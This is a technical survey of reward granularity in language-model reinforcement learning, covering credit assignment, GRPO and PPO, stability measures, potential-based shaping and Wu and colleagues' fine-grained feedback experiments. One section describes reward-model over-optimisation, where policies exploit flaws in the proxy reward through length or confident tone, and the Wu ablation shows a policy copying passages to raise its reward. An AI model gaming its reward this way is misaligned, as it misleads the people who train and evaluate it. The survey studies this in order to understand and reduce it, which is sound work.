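# Rewards at several levels of a response in language-model reinforcement learning, and whether they stabilise training

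## How a language model is trained on a reward, and what counts as stable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and then update the language model so that its answers score higher. The second model usually gives one number for a whole answer, whatever its length. Some newer methods instead reward sentences, phrases or single words, often several of these at once, and many of the researchers behind them report steadier training and better-liked models. The strength of this evidence depends on where the single number enters the training and on what the researchers measured when they called a run stable.

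### From comparisons to a score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Text comes from drawing one token, appending it and repeating. The model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The probability of a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

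$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses to the same prompt and fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$ to those preferences. Finally, they optimise the policy against the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number.

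The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r))$. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. The comparisons don't record which part of a response made it preferred. The reward model is trained on finished responses, so partial responses are unfamiliar input. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, gives this as the reason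 that scoring them tends to produce inaccurate rewards.

The policy then maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's. In practice developers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and adding up $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over their tokens. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalised. The penalty is meant to prevent the failures Lambert describes, in which a policy optimised too far for the score can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters.

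### How one score reaches every token

Almost every method in this field is a policy-gradient method, whose update has the form

$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and it sets the sign and size of the update. In the simplest version, $A_t$ is the score of the whole response, so training on a well-scored 200-token answer with one false sentence makes that sentence more likely too. The update is still correct on average, because the false sentence also appears in worse-scored answers and the errors cancel over many samples. With few samples, the errors that do not cancel add noise. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token reduces this noise without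 changing the expected update.

A less crude version replaces the total score with the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from token $t$ to the end. If the only reward comes at the last token, every token has the same return-to-go, leaving aside the KL penalty, so the change makes no difference. It helps when there are rewards inside the response, because a token is no longer credited with rewards that came before it, and this is most of the theoretical case for finer rewards.

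Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of early RLHF, adds a critic. This is a further network that predicts, from each unfinished prefix $s_t$, the return-to-go, and its prediction $V(s_t)$ serves as the baseline. The reward at each token is that token's share of the KL penalty, and the reward model's score joins in at the last token only. PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation:

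$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 in RLHF, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common value of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 1, the sum would equal the return-to-go minus $V(s_t)$, and the final score would enter every token's advantage at full weight. At 0.95, the error at the last token reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Any other credit the earlier token receives must come from changes in the critic's predictions nearby. Standard PPO therefore already spreads a single score unevenly over tokens, and how well it does so depends on the critic.

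PPO also limits each update. It computes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the response, and it stops raising or lowering the token's probability once the ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1 in that direction. The limit has no effect when the developer makes only one update per batch of responses, because the ratio is then exactly 1.

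Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and response $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which then applies to every one of its tokens. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation 0.5, so each token of the winner gets +1.5, mistakes included, and each token of the losers gets −0.5, good passages included. Standard GRPO also averages the loss within each response, so the same advantage carries a weight of 1/4 on a token in a four-token response and 1/7 in a seven-token one. Credit in GRPO is as coarse as it can be, which makes it the cleaster baseline for testing finer rewards.

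### Levels, and where finer rewards come from

Granularity is the size of the unit that a reward applies to. The smallest unit here is the token and the largest is the whole sequence. Segments are between the two in size, and each is a run of consecutive tokens that a method treats as one unit, such as a phrase, a sentence or a reasoning step. A span is a stretch of text that an annotator or a model has marked for some property, such as being false or irrelevant, and it can start and stop anywhere. Dense rewards are rewards given at many points in a response, and credit assignment is deciding how much each part contributed. A method can combine levels by adding separate rewards, splitting one score or scaling one advantage.

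Rewards for parts of a response can come from three sources. The first is annotation, in which people, or a model in their place, label the parts. Process reward models for mathematical reasoning use labels of correct, neutral or incorrect at the end of each step. The second is comparisons between whole responses. A researcher can define a reward for each segment, combine these into a total and put the total into the Bradley-Terry loss. This needs no new labels, but the data constrain only the totals. The third is an existing reward model. Researchers work out which parts of a response its score depends on, in some cases from the model's attention weights. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deletes single words from a sentence and records how the score changes.

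Annotation is the only one of these sources that adds new judgements about the parts of a response. The others rearrange information already in the comparisons or the reward model. A better arrangement may reduce noise, but it cannot correct a mistaken preference.

### The hypothesis as a chain

The argument for finer rewards is that a single score at the end of a response assigns credit noisily, that noisy credit makes updates unstable, that finer rewards reduce the noise, and that steadier training produces a better final model. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other three are true.

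Chen and colleagues argue that a late score gives noisy credit. They approximate the advantage of each token as $A_t\approx\gamma^{T-t}R(y)-V(s_t)$, where $R(y)$ is the final score and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction. If the prediction is small relative to the score, nearly all tokens in a response have advantages of the same sign, and one update makes the entire response more or less likely. They also argue that variance is higher at early tokens and that longer responses produce larger gradients. The argument depends heavily on the critic being poor, which is plausible early in training but less so later. With $\gamma=1$, the reward term in their variance bound is the same at every position, so any extra noise at early tokens must come from the critic, which has less text to predict from there. The claim about length assumes a plain sum over tokens. Many implementations divide by response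 length, which weakens the claim.

Noisy credit might make updates unstable, but this has to be tested, and instability has other possible causes. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters, always using a single reward per response. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the policy copy that writes the training responses. The largest learning rate that avoided collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. Credit was equally coarse in the runs that collapsed and those that did not, so coarse credit alone was not enough to cause collapse.

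Finer rewards may also add noise. The change in a reward model's score when one word is deleted is an error-prone measurement. Chen and colleagues favour finer rewards, but argue that splitting an uncertain score among tokens amplifies the uncertainty. They prefer to split it only as far as sentences, with limited adjustment below that level.

Stable training does not guarantee a better model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) logs six successive versions of a training run for a coding agent with 14 billion parameters. In the first version, the policy's entropy, the spread of its next-token probabilities, fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, leaving outputs of around four tokens. Tighter constraints on the updates kept the next version from collapsing. In a later version, entropy held steady while reward declined. The sixth stayed stable to step 146 but did not learn, which *What Broke & Why*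 attributes to tasks too hard for a model of that size. It concludes that stability is "necessary, not sufficient". The agent was trained on software tests rather than human preferences, but nothing about the failure is specific to code.

### Measures of stability

Researchers use "stable" to describe several different quantities. Chen and colleagues define the first four measures in the table below, and the other two compare whole runs. The right-hand column lists reasons, other than good training, why a measure might look reassuring.

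| Measure | What researchers compute | What else can make it look good |
|---|---|---|
| KL drift | Average KL divergence between the policy and its starting model over a stretch of training | The policy has learned little |
| Oscillation of the objective | Average absolute change in the PPO objective from one checkpoint to the next | The method shrinks the advantages, and the objective with them |
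| Reward variance | Spread of reward-model scores within an evaluation batch, averaged over time | The responses have become alike |
| Entropy variance | Variance of the policy's entropy over time | Entropy has settled near zero |
| Spread between seeds | Difference in results between runs that differ only in their random seed | Too few seeds |
| Frequency of collapse | Share of runs that break down over a range of learning rates | The runs were too short |

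Unlike the other measures, reward variance describes how much scores differ between responses at one moment. Chen and colleagues themselves say that it does not measure the volatility of the updates.

Results can vary widely between random seeds. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) applies GRPO to school mathematics with a model of about one billion parameters. In one of its settings, accuracy rose from zero to 0.089 with one seed but ended at 0.013 with another. Early steps averaged about 0.6 correct responses out of 256, so which problems the model learned from depended largely on chance. A single run per method would not have given a reliable comparison in that setting.

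Collapse is easy to recognise in extreme cases, but papers define it differently. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), for example, a GRPO run's reward clearly collapsed, dropping from 0.567 to 0.199 within two steps. Song and colleagues define collapse as an abrupt, severe fall in average training reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses entropy instead, classing a run as collapsed if entropy falls below 0.35 times its starting value and as diverged if it rises above 1.8 times that value. By this rule, 8 of 45 runs with one update per batch failed. The count leaves out runs that stopped before step 60, so it may understate how often training broke down.

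Any such count also depends on how long the runs last. Song and colleagues found that among runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate of a run that would collapse may therefore only double the time it takes to do so, and an experimenter who stops it before then will record a success.

The choice of learning rate can also make a comparison of reward designs misleading. In the 80-step sweep in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, accuracy reached 0.526 at a rate of $1\times10^{-5}$. At $3\times10^{-5}$ it reached 0.478 and then fell to 0.372, and at $3\times10^{-6}$ it was still rising at 0.454 when the run ended. Finer rewards change the size of the advantages and so may change which learning rate suits a method. Testing two designs at one shared rate can therefore favour one of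 them.

Low KL drift needs the most caution, because a policy that never trained has a drift of exactly zero. Two policies with equal drift may also have learned different amounts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to get comparable gains. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the reward, while some small, well-aimed changes alter behaviour a great deal. It is more useful to report the gain in reward at each level of KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) does this across sweeps of training settings and repeats its comparisons over five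 seeds.

### Smooth training towards the wrong target

A run can look good on every measure in the table and still make the model worse, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human preference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true objective minus the reward model's score. Over-optimisation occurs when strong optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where features such as length or a confident tone can dominate the score.

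Gao and colleagues measured it by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. Its verdicts on pairs of responses trained smaller proxy models, and the policy then optimised against a proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

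$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here is not the penalty coefficient). The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and everything after that is harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A newer law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has performance growing roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Beyond a certain point extra drift buys nothing unless more comparisons come with it.

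Noisy updates are a separate problem from a flawed reward. Noise varies from batch to batch, so larger batches reduce it, but a flaw in the reward pushes the model in the same direction in every batch. A method with less noise may therefore start exploiting the flaw sooner. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a flawed score among sentences does not remove the flaw.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whatever the penalty. This complicates comparisons between methods, because one that drifts less can end with a better model merely by stopping nearer the peak gold score, without assigning credit any better.

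### Measures of final preference

Whether people like the final model is a separate measurement. Most papers report a judged win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually a strong language model, prefers one model's response to another's. Papers often count ties separately, so a method can win fewer than half of the comparisons and still win more often than it loses.

Three public benchmarks standardise the procedure. AlpacaEval gives a model a fixed set of instructions and reports the win rate of its answers against those of a reference model. Arena-Hard does much the same with difficult prompts from real user conversations. MT-Bench uses two-turn conversations, and its judge grades each answer from 1 to 10.

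Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers. Lambert notes that this bias became common enough for AlpacaEval to adopt a correction for length, and that models with large gains on such tests often did not improve proportionally on Arena, where human users vote. Scores also vary between runs of the same model. Across 14 models in the Olmo 3 project, the standard deviation between runs averaged 1.24 points on AlpacaEval 3, compared with 0.22 on the knowledge test MMLU. A one-point lead on AlpacaEval from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

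The remaining measure is the score from a held-out reward model, one not used to train the policy. It can reveal over-optimisation that the training reward does not show. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the score from the reward model used for training no longer came with gains in the score from the other. The check is weaker when the two reward models have a common origin, because they may share faults. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained against a two-billion-parameter reward model and evaluated with a seven-billion-parameter one from the same family, alongside GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

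## Three ways to combine rewards from several levels

A method that evaluates a response at several levels has to turn those evaluations into one advantage per token. It can add separate rewards, which changes the policy's objective. It can redistribute a single score, which keeps the same objective but changes which tokens get the credit. Or it can reweight a single advantage, which makes the update larger at some tokens and smaller at others.

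This section uses the same example for each scheme. A response has three sentences of equal length and a score of 1. The sentences contribute +2, −1.5 and +0.5 to that score, so the second makes the response worse. The baseline is 0.4. With a single sequence-level reward, every token has an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the update makes all three sentences more likely, including the second.

### Adding separate rewards

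Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, train a separate reward model for each kind of error, such as irrelevance or false statements. Each reward model works with units of its own size and gives one reward per unit, which goes on the unit's last token. Leaving out the KL penalty, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\,R_k(x,y,j).$$

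There are $K$ reward models. Model $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives the reward $R_k(x,y,j)$ to the $j$-th of its $L_k$ units. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]$ is 1 if token $t$ is the last token of that unit and 0 otherwise. Earlier tokens in the unit have no reward of their own, but their return-to-go includes the reward at the unit's end.

In the example, suppose a sentence-level model gives the three sentences +2, −1.5 and +0.5 with weight $w$, and a second model gives the whole response 1 with weight 1. The returns-to-go of the sentences are then $1+w$, $1-w$ and $1+0.5w$. The second sentence, the bad one, has a positive return at $w=0.5$, and its return becomes negative only when $w$ is above 1.

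The weights also affect which response scores highest. A second response with a whole-response reward of 1.5 and sentence rewards that add up to −1 would score 1.3 at $w=0.2$, above the first response's 1.2, but only 1.0 at $w=0.5$, below the first response's 1.5. If sentence rewards are usually positive, the policy can raise its total reward by writing more sentences.

The extra reward models may carry information that a single score lacks, which could help training but also makes experiments harder to interpret. When a policy trained on added rewards beats one trained on a single score, the cause may be better credit assignment or just better information about quality.

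### Redistributing one score

Redistribution starts from one score $R(x,y)$ and splits it into parts $r_1,\dots,r_T$ that add up to it. Each token's update then uses its return-to-go:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=R(x,y),\qquad G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k.$$

If each part of the reward is given at the end of its sentence, the returns-to-go in the example are 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first sentence, −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 for the second, and 0.5 for the third. Without a baseline, the update makes the second sentence less likely and the other two more likely.

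The first sentence gets 1, not 2, because its return-to-go includes everything that follows. The tokens of the first unit get the whole score no matter how it is split. Redistributing the score can therefore make credit more precise only for later text, unless the algorithm also discounts distant rewards.

Whether the second sentence becomes less likely also depends on the baseline. If responses with the same first sentence usually lose two points from there on, a return of −1 is better than expected, and training should make the second sentence more likely.

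### Reweighting one advantage

Reweighting starts from the sequence-level advantage $A$ and multiplies it by a weight at each token:

$$A_t=\tilde w_t\,A,\qquad \tilde w_t\ge 0,\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde w_t=1.$$

Chen and colleagues describe S2T-RLHF as splitting a score among sentences and then tokens, but their PPO implementation uses the split only to set weights of this kind. If the three sentences have weights of 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2, their advantages are 0.9, 0.18 and 0.72. The update still reinforces the bad sentence, though less than before. Non-negative weights cannot make the update penalise that sentence, because the sign of its advantage comes from $A$.

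When a response scores below the baseline, its best sentence would get the largest penalty. With a score of 0.1, for example, the advantage would be −0.3, and the same weights would give the sentences −0.45, −0.09 and −0.36. To avoid this, the weights would have to be high for good sentences in good responses and for bad sentences in bad ones.

| Scheme | Quantity | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
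|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Advantage | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Adding, $w=0.5$ | Return-to-go before any baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Redistribution | Return-to-go before any baseline | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Reweighting | Advantage | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

### When redistribution leaves the expected update unchanged

Redistributing a single score changes the credit that tokens get, but under one condition it leaves the average update unchanged. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and all tokens before $t$, and let $C_t=\sum_{k<t}r_k$ be the credit assigned before position $t$. The rewards $r_k$ add up to the score $R$, so $G_t=R-C_t$. Using $G_t$ in place of $R$ therefore subtracts $C_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ from the update at position $t$.

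The condition is that each part $r_k$ depends only on the prompt and the text up to token $k$. $C_t$ is then already settled when the policy draws token $t$, and it can come outside the average over possible tokens $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,\big|\,s_t\big]=C_t\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)=C_t\,\nabla_\theta\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)=0.$$

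The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) uses this argument to justify dropping past rewards in general. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) proves a broader version, in which the subtracted term can be any function of what came before the action.

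The result does not require the split to be accurate. A method could give most of the credit to the wrong sentences and the expected update would still be correct. What changes is the variance. The multiplier on the gradient has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(R-C_t)=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(C_t)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,C_t),$$

which is lower than $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ only if the covariance is more than half of $\mathrm{Var}(C_t)$. Credit that tracks the final score reduces the noise. Credit that is unrelated to the score but varies just as much doubles the variance. An unbiased redistribution can therefore make training less steady than a single score would.

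Added rewards must also not depend on later text if past rewards are to be left out without harm. In their experiment on toxic text, Wu and colleagues reward each sentence by how much it lowers the measured toxicity of the text so far, so later sentences don't affect its reward. In their general formula, however, each reward model takes the finished response as input, so the reward for an early sentence can depend on what comes after it.

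### Credit computed from the finished response

Several redistribution methods do not meet the condition. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values, which divide a joint payoff among the members of a group. The credit for a sentence is the average change in score from adding it to different subsets of the other sentences, including later ones. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, computed once the response is complete. In both methods, credit for the opening depends on text the policy wrote later.

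A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a policy has written an opening sentence and continues with ending A or ending B with equal probability. The response scores 1 with A and 0.5 with B, so training should favour A. If the method gives ending A 10% of its response's credit and ending B 80% of its response's credit, their returns-to-go are 0.1 and 0.4, and the update favours B. Drawing more samples does not correct this, and neither does subtracting a baseline, which lowers both returns equally.

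Both splits add up to the correct score, but the opening gets 0.9 when A follows and 0.1 when B follows. The choice of ending caused that difference, yet the ending's return-to-go excludes the opening's reward because it came earlier.

Cao and colleagues state a theorem that their rewards and the original score have the same optimal policies. The totals are equal, so the two objectives are the same. But when early credit depends on later text, an update based on returns-to-go does not in general follow the gradient of that objective.

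Reweighting has a similar flaw. If the opening and the ending are equally long, the shares above give ending A a weight of 0.2 and ending B a weight of 1.6. With a baseline of 0.4, the sequence-level advantages are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. The weighted advantages are then 0.12 and 0.16, so the update again favours B, the worse ending. A better baseline helps in this case. With a baseline of 0.75, the average score after this opening, the weighted advantages are 0.05 and −0.4, and the update favours A.

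In general, a weight that depends on the chosen token or on later text does not factor out of the average. The baseline, which adds no bias in an ordinary policy gradient, then becomes a source of bias too, because the weighted baseline term no longer averages to zero. Weights that depend only on earlier text are less harmful because they leave the direction of the expected update at each position unchanged. But they make some positions count more than others, so the sum over positions is usually not the gradient of the expected score.

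Chen and colleagues note that their weighting preserves the expected advantage, but they take this expectation over the tokens of one response. An unbiased update needs the right average over the responses the policy might generate.

Standard GRPO already does a mild form of reweighting. It divides by response length, so the weight on each token depends on the finished response. Shen and colleagues point out that long wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token than short wrong ones.

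Only experiments can show how much this bias matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than variance, since a biased method can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data. However, their estimator is also biased whenever $\lambda$ is below 1 and the critic is imperfect. The usual PPO baseline is therefore biased too, and a credit method with a small bias could still outperform it by reducing variance enough.

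### Potential-based shaping

Many papers on dense rewards appeal to a theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The theorem concerns adding an extra reward $F$ to each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. If

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

then the optimal policies with the extra reward are the same as those without it. The form is also necessary when nothing further is known about the task. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) puts the result, no other added reward preserves the optimal policies whatever the rules by which one state leads to the next.

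For text, a state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. With $\gamma=1$, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra rewards along a response add up to the final potential minus the potential of the prompt. If every finished response has potential zero, this sum is $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for all responses to the prompt $x$, so the extra rewards cannot change which response is best.

A reward model can supply the potential. In Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, the reward for a token is the score of the text up to and including it minus the score of the text before it:

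$$r_t=R_\phi(x,y_{\le t})-R_\phi(x,y_{<t}),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=R_\phi(x,y)-R_\phi(x,\varnothing).$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty response. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sum is the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. In the three-sentence example, prefix scores of 0, 2, 0.5 and 1 give differences of +2, −1.5 and +0.5, which add to 1. Rewarding these differences is potential-based shaping with $\Phi(s_t)=R_\phi(x,y_{<t})$ for unfinished text. The last step removes the remaining potential and adds the final score.

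For text, shaping and the earlier condition on redistribution are equivalent. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix, so if each part depends only on the text so far, the running total $C_t$ of the parts is a function of the prefix and can serve as the potential. Conversely, shaping with a potential that is a function of the prefix always gives parts that depend only on the text so far. These parts add up to the score minus a constant for each prompt.

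The theorem requires the potential to be a function of the state, which also gives a way to check whether a method really uses shaping. Chan and colleagues present a proof for their attention-based split, in which the potential is the final score multiplied by the attention on the tokens so far. But both the score and the attention come from the finished response. If the policy can continue a prefix in two ways, the same prefix can have two values, so the proposed potential is not a function of the state. They observe that a prefix determines its ending if the model always picks its most likely token, and that otherwise one could average over endings. But reinforcement learning needs sampled responses, and averaging would require many continuations of each prefix.

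Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the optimal policy, and a real run ends well before reaching it. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can still produce different models after the same number of updates, and training can be far less stable with one than with the other.

### What a critic already supplies

The predictions of PPO's critic can do most of what redistribution does. Treat each sentence of the example as one step, and suppose a good critic predicts 0.4 from the prompt, 2 after the first sentence and 0.5 after the second. Keep the single reward of 1 at the end. With $\lambda=1$, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that sentence:

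$$1-0.4=0.6,\qquad 1-2=-1,\qquad 1-0.5=0.5.$$

The second sentence becomes less likely without any dense reward. These values equal the returns-to-go under redistribution, except that the first is lower by the baseline of 0.4.

Schulman and colleagues show why the two agree. Shaping lowers the expected return from a state by $\Phi(s)$, whichever action the policy takes there, so it does not change the true advantage of each action, which is a difference between two expected returns. Using the critic as the potential turns the shaped reward into the prediction error $\delta_t$ of generalised advantage estimation. PPO with a critic in this sense already uses dense rewards.

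The overlap is exact for any $\lambda$. With $\gamma=1$, adding shaping rewards while using a critic $V$ gives

$$\delta_t=r_t+\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})+V(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[\Phi(s_t)+V(s_t)\big].$$

Using $\Phi+V$ as the critic and leaving the reward unchanged would produce the same number. Similarly, Wiewiora (2011) proves that algorithms that learn a value for every action in every state make the same updates throughout learning whether they initialise those values with the potential or add the shaping rewards.

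A shaping reward thus gives the critic a head start. If the potential is close to the expected final score, the critic only has to learn the small difference between the two. The benefit should be largest early in training, when the critic's estimates are poor, and should fade as they improve. A comparison against PPO with a small or poorly trained critic will therefore overstate what the dense reward adds. Giving the baseline an equally good critic would be more informative. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains a reward model so that its prefix scores estimate the final score, and the same model can then serve as PPO's critic.

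Added rewards are a partial exception, because a critic can predict only the rewards it is trained on. If new labels identify false sentences that the overall score missed, a critic trained on that score can't recover that information. Redistributing rewards may also help more in GRPO, which has no critic, because good prefix scores could reduce noise that nothing else in the algorithm removes.

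## Separate rewards for phrases, sentences and whole answers

Much of the later work on rewards at several levels builds on experiments by Wu and colleagues in 2023. They argued that annotators find it hard to compare two long answers with different faults, so they asked annotators to mark the errors and used those marks as labels for their separate reward models.

### Three reward models for one answer

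Wu and colleagues' main task was long-form question answering. The questions are ambiguous and come with Wikipedia passages, and a good answer is about 65 words long. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. They first fine-tuned the policy, a T5-large model, on 1,000 human-written answers. The policy then answered the remaining training and development questions, and crowdworkers marked the errors in one answer per question.

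Workers highlighted the shortest stretch of text that contained an error and assigned the error a single type. They checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. They also listed the passage sentences containing information missing from the answer, and wrote a corrected answer.

Two workers annotated each of 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether there was a relevance error in 83% of sub-sentences (the pieces between commas or semicolons) and on whether there was a factual error in 92% of sentences. Wu and colleagues therefore rewarded relevance by sub-sentence and factuality by sentence. They chose these units because annotators could agree on them, so the units may not be the best ones for learning.

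| Reward model | Unit | Reward | Accuracy on development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
| Factual accuracy | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Score | 70.9% of pairs |
| Overall preference (baseline) | Whole answer | Score | 57.2% of pairs |

Wu and colleagues take the gap between the last two rows as evidence that overall quality is harder to judge than a single aspect. But the two models also predict different kinds of labels. A program built the completeness pairs by checking which passage sentences each answer drew on, whereas people chose directly between the answers in the preference pairs. The program's labels may be more regular and therefore easier to predict.

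### How the weights shape the answer

In the main experiment, the rewards had weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. A sentence that passed the factual check added 0.5 to the total, and one that failed subtracted 0.5. About 75% of the starting policy's sentences passed, so an extra sentence added 0.25 on average (0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5). The factual reward alone therefore encouraged longer answers. The relevance reward counteracted this by subtracting 0.3 for each irrelevant sub-sentence.

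Removing one reward model at a time shows how much they offset each other. Without the relevance model, answers grew from 102 to 179 tokens on average, and the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual model, the policy answered directly without using the passages, and the share of sentences passing the factual check fell from 82.5% to 64.0%.

Smaller changes in the weights move the policy along the same trade-off. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, average length fell from 110 to 75 tokens. The share of sub-sentences passing the relevance check rose from 42.5% to 63.7%, but the share of sentences passing the factual check fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. The rewards also conflicted within a run. The relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell and then rose.

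### Results, and what the comparison isolates

The baseline was PPO with a single preference reward model, trained on the same group of workers' comparisons of four answers to each question. In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, the policy with three rewards made fewer relevance and factual errors than the baseline. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest.

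The advantage in overall quality was smaller. Workers preferred the policy with three rewards in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the baseline in 24.5% (49 answers). If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in ten. The policy with three rewards also had better automatic scores, but these came from the reward models used to train it. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written answers, the two policies were almost level at 49.93 and 49.84.

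Even a clear win would not have shown that granularity was the cause, because the two policies differed in annotation type, in the number and accuracy of their reward models, and in unit size. An experimenter could isolate granularity by keeping all three reward models and giving their total reward on the last token, but Wu and colleagues did not include such a run. They also used a critic smaller than the policy, which tends to favour dense rewards.

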